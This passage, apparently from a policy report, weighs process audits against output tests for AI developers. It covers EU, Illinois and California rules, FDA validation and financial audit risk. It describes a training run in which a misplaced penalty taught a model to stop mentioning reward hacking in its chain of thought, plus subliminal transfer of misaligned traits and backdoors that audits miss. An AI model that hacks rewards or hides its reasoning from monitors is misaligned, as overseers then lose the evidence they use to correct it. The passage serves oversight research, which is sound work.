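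None of them would have known why. The cause matters because a developer that blamed a weak penalty might have strengthened it and taught the model to conceal even more. Google could tell the explanations apart because it had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the visible reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. An outsider can't make this comparison without access to the training system or its records.

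A process audit could easily have missed the error too. Because the error was an accident, the written reward design presumably described a penalty on the work alone, and an auditor who read only that document would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have had to look at what the grader actually received. If the grader's input included the model's private reasoning every time, a few examples would have been enough to show it.

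This was one small run, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a production model. But the result affects how much auditors can trust their other evidence. METR's conclusion that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment depended partly on monitors that read the chain of thought. Such a monitor is much less useful if training has penalised the model for writing down what the monitor looks for. A clean report can't show whether this has happened, because the monitor would also give a clean report on a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts.

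Outsiders may not have a suitable test when a model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. A training error did not necessarily cause this ability, but an auditor can ask whether any reward depended on the chain of thought long before someone builds a benchmark to measure the consequences.

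### Data that looks harmless

Reading the training data has a more basic limit, because a reader can't see some of what a model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an experiment on pairs of models. The researchers made a "teacher" from a base model, either by instructing it to have some trait or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). The teacher then produced data on an unrelated subject. In the best-known version, the trait was a love of owls and the data consisted only of number sequences.

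The researchers filtered references to the trait out of the data, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on what was left. This "student" picked up the teacher's preference. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the published study, reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

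More worrying traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. So did a student trained on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning about mathematics, after the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no visible signs of misalignment.

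Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the traits by inspecting the data. They read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits. Language models they asked to classify the data did not reliably detect them either. An auditor could therefore read every line of such a data set, find no fault and still misjudge its effect.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. The effect did occur in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

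Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the condition. A simplified version of the reasoning runs as follows. Let the student start from the base model's parameters, and let the teacher's parameters differ from them by a small change Δ. For any input, that change alters the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J describes how the base model's output responds to small changes in each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters move by:

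step = η × JᵀJΔ

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the step by Δ:

Δ · step = η × ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, neither toward it nor away from it. The argument fails if the two start from different base models, because a given parameter may then have a different function in each. The argument also covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait will survive ordinary fine-tuning.

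Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that service, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those results depended on LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that the traits they studied were simple, and nobody yet knows exactly how the data carries them.

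These findings make it more important to record where training data came from, since reading the data can miss what a model will learn from it. An auditor can't detect a preference for owls by reading a list of numbers. But a good record would show that another model wrote the numbers and that it shared a base with the model under audit. The auditor could then test the teacher for unwanted traits. If the effect does depend on LoRA, the auditor would also need to know the fine-tuning method, which is another fact about the training process.

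### What Moonshot's filter achieved

An examiner may learn little about a model from even an accurate record of what its developer removed from training. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters it planned to let anyone download. During development, it had noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

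Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material at two stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 scored 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 points over K3, and the cuts cancelled about a sixth of that gain. An auditor who had read only the data policy would have known about the cuts and could reasonably have expected a model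 with weak hacking skills.

A more favourable reading of the same numbers is that the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who needs one particular exploit to work would notice the difference. But the model could still exploit four out of five flaws in the test, probably in large part because of its general coding ability. A developer can delete lessons on breaking into software far more easily than the understanding of software that makes break-ins possible.

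Only a test could show how little the filter had achieved, but the test was so informative because Moonshot had a version of the model without the cuts. An outsider who downloads the released model can reproduce the 81% result but not the 90.5% result. When a developer claims that a safety measure worked, an auditor could therefore ask for the same test on a version trained without it. This would be expensive only if the developer had to train that version specially.

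### Can an auditor verify the developer's account?

The discussion so far assumes that the developer's records are accurate. Choi and colleagues asked how an auditor could catch a developer that lies about its data. The auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited combined. They propose instead that the auditor demand a training transcript and check it for signs of forgery.

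A transcript contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The auditor makes three kinds of checks.

Training begins with random parameters and a random order of examples, and a dishonest developer could choose both to make a false account of the training data fit. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to derive the random numbers from a digest of the whole data set. If the developer later changes even one character in its account of the data, the order will be completely different and won't match the checkpoints.

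Next, the auditor looks for fresh memories. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

An auditor can measure memorisation by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, on a training example with its loss on text it has never seen. The lower the loss on the example relative to the unseen text, the greater the memorisation. If the developer's account of the training is true, memorisation of each batch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that batch. The auditor can test this on 1% of the examples. This test and the check on data order together use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

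Finally, the auditor can pick a segment of training between two checkpoints, rerun it on the reported data and see whether this produces the reported parameters. This is the strongest check, but it also takes the most compute, so the auditor can do it for only a few segments.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that they trained themselves, and also on Pythia, a family of open models. They simulated four kinds of deception.

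| Deception | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|
| Joining parts of two different training runs | The parameters jump, and the model has no memory of data from before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over a jump | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memories |
| Claiming to have used data that the developer left out | The model has not memorised some of the claimed examples |
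| Training on extra, undisclosed data | Repeating the segment gives different parameters |

The last deception is the one a safety auditor would worry about most, and it is the hardest to catch. The auditor can't test the model's memory of a text that nobody has disclosed. That leaves repeating segments, and the auditor has to choose the right ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer hid data in a tenth of them. If the auditor repeats 30 at random, the chance of hitting at least one is:

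1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the developer hid data in only one segment, the chance of detecting it falls to 3%, and the auditor would have to repeat 950 segments to raise that chance to 95%. A large addition to one segment may still stand out because it moves the parameters further than usual, but a modest one may not. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they use a random sample to look for a handful of important emails in a null set.

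Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a backdoor that a developer inserted with a few examples or a small adjustment to the parameters. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. That is a large gap, because Google's penalty acted during reinforcement learning, and so did some of the security tasks that Moonshot removed.

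The auditor also needs the developer's data, parameters and code, along with hardware that can reproduce the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the framework that Choi and colleagues build on, notes that developers would probably refuse to reveal this information.

### Progress since 2023

Researchers have since made the checks more exact, less computationally demanding and, to a lesser extent, more private. They haven't yet done all three at once for a model close in size to the best ones.

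Two computers that perform the same training step usually get slightly different answers, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the machines add numbers. Choi and colleagues therefore had to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide changes within that tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that fixes the order of every operation, so that anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine and get a result that is identical down to the last bit. No single auditor could replay everything, so many independent auditors each certify a few steps until they have covered the whole run.

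If they do cover it, a developer can't hide even one extra example. But the project achieves this by publishing the full pretraining data, the code and every checkpoint, and a company that sells access to its model would be giving away its product if it did the same. Auditors can verify every step of the training by replaying it, but they can't tell from the replay what the model learned from its data. They could confirm that a model had trained on the owl-loving model's numbers, but not that it had picked up a love of owls from them.

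Less demanding checks might suit a commercial developer better. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick "fingerprints" of how a model behaves during training with occasional demands to replay part of the run. The developer must produce the evidence, and the auditor can repeat the challenges to reduce the chance that a false account passes. The auditor can also ask whether a particular piece of data was used in training, which would help check a claim like Moonshot's. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 1,400 times as many as the largest model they tested.

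*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies sealed records and selective replay to outsourced fine-tuning, and includes a prototype run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The auditor still sees the checkpoints and data needed for each replay. Storage alone can make it hard for outsiders to check an audit. The paper's public archive lists 172 large files of model data without including them, so readers can inspect the recorded decisions but can't rerun every audit.

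If the two sides distrust each other more, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving the full transcript to a data centre that both trust. Repeating parts of the run there could verify practically every property of the training. AI chips could also save occasional signed snapshots of their own memory, which would make it harder to pass off a forged transcript as real. The report estimated that this was one to five years away.

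Cryptographers hope to avoid disclosure altogether with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing the data it used. In one scheme, a developer commits to its training data and finished model, proves that training on that data produced the model, and later answers an auditor's questions about both with further proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work on such proofs of training as only beginning to produce prototypes.

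The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training process for a large language model. They propose instead that the developer commit to its finished model, so that it can't swap in another one later. The auditor then chooses some test sequences, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them without revealing the model or its training data. In benchmarks of the main operations, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

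The proof establishes how a particular model scores on particular texts. The developer could have reached that score by any route, so this isn't a process audit. An auditor could use the proof to confirm that a company tested the same model it released, but not to find out whether a penalty had affected the model's reasoning.

### How far the seed-set argument carries over

Grossman and Cormack warned that seed sets offer "false comfort", and much of this evidence supports them. Moonshot, for example, could give an accurate account of the data it removed and still release a model that was very good at hacking. Verifying the account more thoroughly would not have prevented this, because nothing in it was false.

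Subliminal learning makes the warning stronger. An opponent who read a mislabelled document in a seed set could see the mistake, but Cloud and colleagues couldn't see the trait in their data even though they knew which one they were looking for.

But the case against disclosing seed sets depended partly on small mistakes doing little harm, as Judge Parker reasoned in *Winfield*. A fault in a reward design is different because it can affect every score the model receives. It is more like a mistaken instruction to the whole review team, which an opponent could spot quickly in a small sample of the training documents.

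The courts could also leave the training unexamined because they had another check that didn't depend on it. A badly chosen seed set makes a search worse, but lawyers later draw a random sample from the null set, and the training doesn't change what those rejected documents contain. Google's penalty, by contrast, changed the model's written reasoning, which is among the best evidence testers and monitors have. An auditor who doesn't examine an AI model's training may therefore be relying on a test that the training has already made unreliable.

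## What do current laws and audit proposals require?

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 require AI developers to describe how they manage risk, and some let an outsider check the description. A voluntary European code provides for outside tests of the most advanced models. Neither the EU nor any US state yet requires an independent audit of how developers train those models. EU lawmakers have postponed the EU's most thorough inspections of AI development until at least December 2027, and the first annual audits required by a US state begin in 2028.

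### Inspecting high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that recognises faces or screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements.

Many providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems. The EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and seven of them require no outside assessor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider can also assess itself if it has fully applied recognised standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation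 that a national authority has approved for this work.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing its AI. It then examines the documentation for the particular system and can see all the training and testing data if it needs to. If the provider's tests are inadequate, the notified body must run its own. It can ask for the model, including its parameters, only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

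When parties to US lawsuits used technology-assisted review to find relevant documents, judges mostly looked first at the documents produced, and at the software's training only if something seemed wrong. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can inspect training data without first finding a fault in the system. If the data does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, and can visit the provider's premises and run more tests during them.

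None of this is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Most systems already on sale by the new dates will be exempt unless their designs change significantly.

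The same amendment requires an outside body that assesses AI in a regulated product to examine the company's quality management system as well. The earlier text listed only checks on the data, tests and model.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The models behind chatbots and AI agents have separate rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer's main duties are to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a detailed summary of its training content, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

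The summary can help authors and publishers work out whether a developer used their books or articles. It is much less useful to a safety auditor because it covers the training content but not the rewards. It could not have revealed a mistake like Google's misplaced penalty.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* explains that the developer of such a model must also test it, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer can run these tests itself.

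The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus added powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many popular chatbots. The Commission's AI Office can enter the company's EU premises, question its staff and appoint outside auditors.

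If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion a year, that is almost €7 million a day. These are strong powers, but the office can choose when to use them, so neither developers nor the public can assume that an inspection will take place.

### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

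The EU's 2025 Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an independent output audit. It is voluntary, and developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The independent experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* expected the chapter's obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer that signs this chapter agrees to let qualified outsiders test its model before release, as well as running its own tests. Where appropriate, the testers should see the model's internal activity, its chain of thought, relevant training data and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, compared with the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra.

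Signatories must also give outside researchers free access to the model after release. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI had much more control than this over METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR tested Sol before release, and the limit on delays covers only tests done after release.

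A developer can skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of its general abilities and of the abilities relevant to the risk, and the developer must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk. The exemption seems sensible for a small model that can do less than its predecessors, and a new leading model would rarely qualify. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the earlier model may never have had an outside test, because any model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference.

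The other exemption is for developers that can't find qualified testers. They must have started looking early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evidence into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of testers would therefore weaken the Code just when many companies were releasing models.

The Code also covers the development process, but it relies mostly on the developer's own account. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report describing its training methods and data. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has followed its own safety framework. The AI Office is in a similar position to Judge Parker in *Winfield*, who read New York City's description of its training in private, but the Office has more staff than a judge and can demand more information.

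### Disclosure in California and New York

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it later amended. Both laws generally require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Neither requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

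A company that publishes a safety plan gives employees, journalists and regulators something to hold it to. But outsiders can seldom tell whether the company follows the plan, because most of the evidence is in its own records. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

Other states have copied much of the approach. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. The main difference is that Illinois added an audit requirement. OpenAI has endorsed the laws' shared framework as the basis for a national standard.

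### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. The details below come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

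The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds and how it protects the model from theft.

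Every year an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements. The auditor must describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. This process audit mainly covers how the developer manages risk. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or examine its training data.

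The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with that rule. This could bring the auditor closer to the model's behaviour, because checking a published claim might require comparing it with the company's test results. But the law grants access to "materials" without mentioning the model, so an auditor who doubted those results might have no right to repeat the tests.

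In Illinois, the developer also writes the plan that the auditor will check it against, so a company that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot. If the plan doesn't cover whether graders may reward or penalise a model's private reasoning, an auditor could find a mistake like Google's and still report full compliance. In *Valsartan*, by contrast, Judge Schneider held Teva to a protocol that its opponents had helped to negotiate.

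The law limits how a developer can influence the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to hold an audit or to follow the plan. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

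The Illinois law and the EU Code divide the work in opposite ways. Under the Code, outsiders test the model and the developer checks whether it has followed its own framework. Illinois lets the developer do its own model testing but has outsiders check whether it has followed its plan. A large company could be subject to both without any single outsider both testing the model and checking the company's compliance.

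### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

Companies can also volunteer for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. To qualify, an organisation needs a working system of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews for the AI it develops or uses. A certification body reads the records, interviews staff and checks that people follow the procedures, then returns regularly to check again.

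The certificate covers the company's management system, within the scope the company chooses. It can give a customer reasonable confidence that someone is responsible for assessing risks and that the company has a way to correct mistakes. It does not certify that any particular model is safe or that the company's acceptable level of risk is low enough. A company could follow its procedures carefully and still release a model that attacks outside targets, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation.

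An EU notified body also starts with the management system, but then examines a specific product's documentation and can test the product. The ISO certificate is therefore better evidence about a company's processes than about its products.

### A promise to hire auditors

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House. In December they agreed that each company would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of January 2027, each is also to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

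The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The published commitments also leave open the main question of what auditors should examine, because a company could satisfy "hire an external auditor" with a review of its paperwork, a test of its models or both. Still, the accord makes it harder for these six companies to argue that an outside audit is unacceptable in principle.

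The table compares the schemes by what an outsider would examine.

| Scheme | What the outsider examines | Who does it | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Management system and documentation, with tests if needed | Notified body, for some systems | Data, and the model as a last resort | No certificate if the system fails |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | The model's behaviour | Independent testers | The model, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards | Developer considers the results before release |
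| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Published plans and reports | No required auditor | Public documents | Civil penalties for violations |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the developer's plan | Independent auditor | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Published report, and fines for violations |
| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | Management system | Certification body | Records and staff | Certificate granted or refused |
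| White House accord, voluntary | Not specified | External auditor | Not specified | No legal penalty |

### Who audits the auditors?

Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has few of these. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for AI transparency laws and advised lawmakers on several of these bills.

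California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards for auditing organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting AI audits. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which its lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

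The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. This shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but the collapse came too late to prevent the fraud. Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, whereas AI auditors have no agreed level of risk at which a model should fail an audit.

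Another California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors working inside a company could see problems as they arose. But they might also come to see the company's staff as colleagues, so the law would need to protect their independence.

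### From compliance reviews to deeper audits

Policy researchers disagree more about how much outsiders should check AI companies than about whether they should check them at all. The more modest proposal is a third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Illinois has largely turned this idea into law. Such a review is easier to introduce now because it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be, but a company with a weak framework can still pass.

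Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. He and his colleagues want auditors to go further by verifying a company's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. The auditors would have secure access to information that the public can't see.

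The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit report can tell how much confidence it deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check it continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The lower levels resemble work that METR and Apollo already do. The highest would need methods that can verify the training records of the largest models.

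People at many organisations support the proposal, including METR, Apollo, several universities and a company that insures AI. Those who test models professionally know which kinds of access they lack. But some supporters' employers would gain work or influence if governments made audits compulsory, so regulators should ask for evidence that each extra level of access finds problems that a cheaper audit would miss.

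### Secrets, security and cost

Developers object to deeper audits mainly over trade secrets, security and cost. Lawmakers have taken the concerns about trade secrets and security seriously. In Illinois, a developer can require auditors to work on its premises, forbid them to copy documents, and restrict their note-taking. EU notified bodies that ask for a model's parameters must respect trade-secret law.

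The worry about secrets is strongest for training methods. Few people can audit a leading model, and an auditor who learns how one company trains its models may later work for a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and limits on changing jobs can reduce this risk. Restricting auditors' notes damages the audit more than these measures do. An auditor who can't copy anything will struggle to compare thousands of records or ask another expert to check a calculation, and regulators may be unable to review the auditor's reasoning later.

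*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats security as a problem for outside evaluators to solve, and discusses safeguards that protect both the evaluators and the developer's private data. Sending an auditor a copy of the model gives thieves a second place to steal it from. Remote access avoids this by keeping the model on the developer's computers, but the auditor then has to trust that those computers are running the model the public will use. The cryptographic commitments that Liang and colleagues propose could eventually let auditors check this.

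Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Illinois exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its audit, and the EU Code offers smaller companies help and simpler reporting. A large developer may lose more money from delay than from the auditor's fees, since 20 business days is four weeks and competitors release new models every few months. Developers could shorten the delay by giving testers an early version, but the testers would then have to check that their findings still applied to the final one.

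A developer that objects to the cost of an audit should be able to say what the audit would involve and how long it would take. In *City of Rockford*, Judge Johnston similarly expected Mallinckrodt to support its complaint about the expense of sampling.

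## How could one audit combine process checks and output tests?

An auditor could examine the developer's process first, then use the findings to decide what to test, how much to test and which results to distrust. Financial auditors and drug regulators already work in roughly this way, but their experience only partly applies to AI. Good controls at a developer do little to reduce the number of tests an auditor needs, though the auditor can use training records to decide where to test and to check whether a test still works.

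### The audit risk model

Financial auditors can't check every transaction. They look at a company's controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment, and then test a sample of entries in the accounts. If the controls are good, the sample can be smaller. The usual way to relate the two is the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 1101* defines inherent risk as how prone an item in the accounts is to a serious error or fraud, leaving aside any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests will also miss it. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong.

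Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 1, the maximum. With no reliance on controls, control risk is also 1, so detection risk can be no more than 5%. If the auditor believes the controls would catch a serious error about half the time, control risk is 0.5, and:

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 0.10

Now apply this to an AI model that would be unacceptable if it failed in 1% of uses. The earlier calculation of clean tests allowed a 5% chance of missing such a model. With the allowed detection risk in place of the 5%, the number of clean tests, n, is:

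n = ln(detection risk) ÷ ln(0.99)

| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 230 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 161 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 69 |

Controls that catch half of all serious faults save the auditor 69 tests, or 23%. Each further halving of control risk saves another 69. The percentage savings are the same for rarer failures, so an auditor who wanted to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would still need about 2.3 million clean tests, down from 3 million.

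Auditors must also test the controls before the PCAOB lets them set control risk below the maximum. In an example from *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, an auditor checks 60 uses of a control, finds that staff followed it every time, and may conclude that they probably ignore it less than 5% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, an AI auditor would be checking 60 records to avoid 69 tests, which is worthwhile only if the tests are expensive.

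Those 60 records would show that staff followed the control, but not that it catches half of all serious faults. To know that, the auditor would need a record of which faults the control caught and which it missed. No developer has released enough leading models to supply one, so a control risk of 0.5 would be largely a guess.

Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent. The PCAOB makes this assumption in its illustration, and cautions that the model leaves out some factors. In AI, one mistake can increase two of the risks at once. Google's misplaced penalty got past the company's controls and also made the model's written reasoning less informative to testers. If a fault that escapes the controls also raises the chance that tests miss it from 10% to 60%, audit risk is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, when the auditor believes it is 5%.

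Even a correct 5% failure rate is easy to mistake for the share of approved models that are faulty. Suppose 100 models would all be faulty without controls. The controls fix 50, and the tests miss 10% of the other 50, so five faulty models pass. If all 50 sound models also pass, the auditor approves 55 models, and five of them, or 9%, are faulty.

The PCAOB's version of the audit risk model also treats the risk of choosing the wrong test, or of failing to recognise an error in plain view, as negligible. That assumption suits accounts better than AI, and an auditor can't make it when the AI system may detect that it is being tested.

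### Why drug makers can't rely on testing

Drug regulators give the process even more weight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that inspecting and testing a drug isn't enough to adequately assure its quality. In guidance from 2004, the FDA calculated that if ten vials in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20 for sterility, the batch has a 98% chance of passing. The manufacturer can't test every vial, because that would destroy the whole batch.

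The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides validation into three stages. The manufacturer first designs the process and learns what makes its results vary. It then shows, using the real factory, equipment and staff, that the process reliably makes a good product. This stage requires more sampling than normal production, and the manufacturer must complete it before selling the drug. In the third stage, the manufacturer keeps collecting data for as long as it makes the drug, and reduces sampling only once it knows how much the product varies. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the drug.

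For some products, process evidence can replace the final test. Since 1985 the FDA has accepted this for drugs that manufacturers sterilise with moist heat at the end of production. The FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) explains that the manufacturer can calculate that the chance of microbes surviving in any one unit is below one in a million, which no feasible sterility test could establish. The manufacturer has to show that each load stayed within set limits, such as a minimum sterilisation time, and can't use a passing sterility test to justify releasing a load that didn't.

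AI developers are a long way from being able to do this. A drug maker repeats the same process for years, while an AI developer trains each leading model once or a few times and then changes the method. Biologists also understand how heat kills microbes well enough to calculate how many will survive, but nobody can calculate from a model's training settings how often it will attack a website. An AI auditor therefore doesn't know enough to skip the output tests just because the training looked sound.

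The rule about failed loads is much easier to adopt. If an auditor finds that training penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts, a clean report from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning should not cancel that finding. The FDA also asks for special attention to the process when a quality is hard to measure in the product, as with viral contamination. By the same principle, AI auditors would focus on the training decisions most likely to affect concealment, because tests are weakest at detecting it.

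### Regulating results or management

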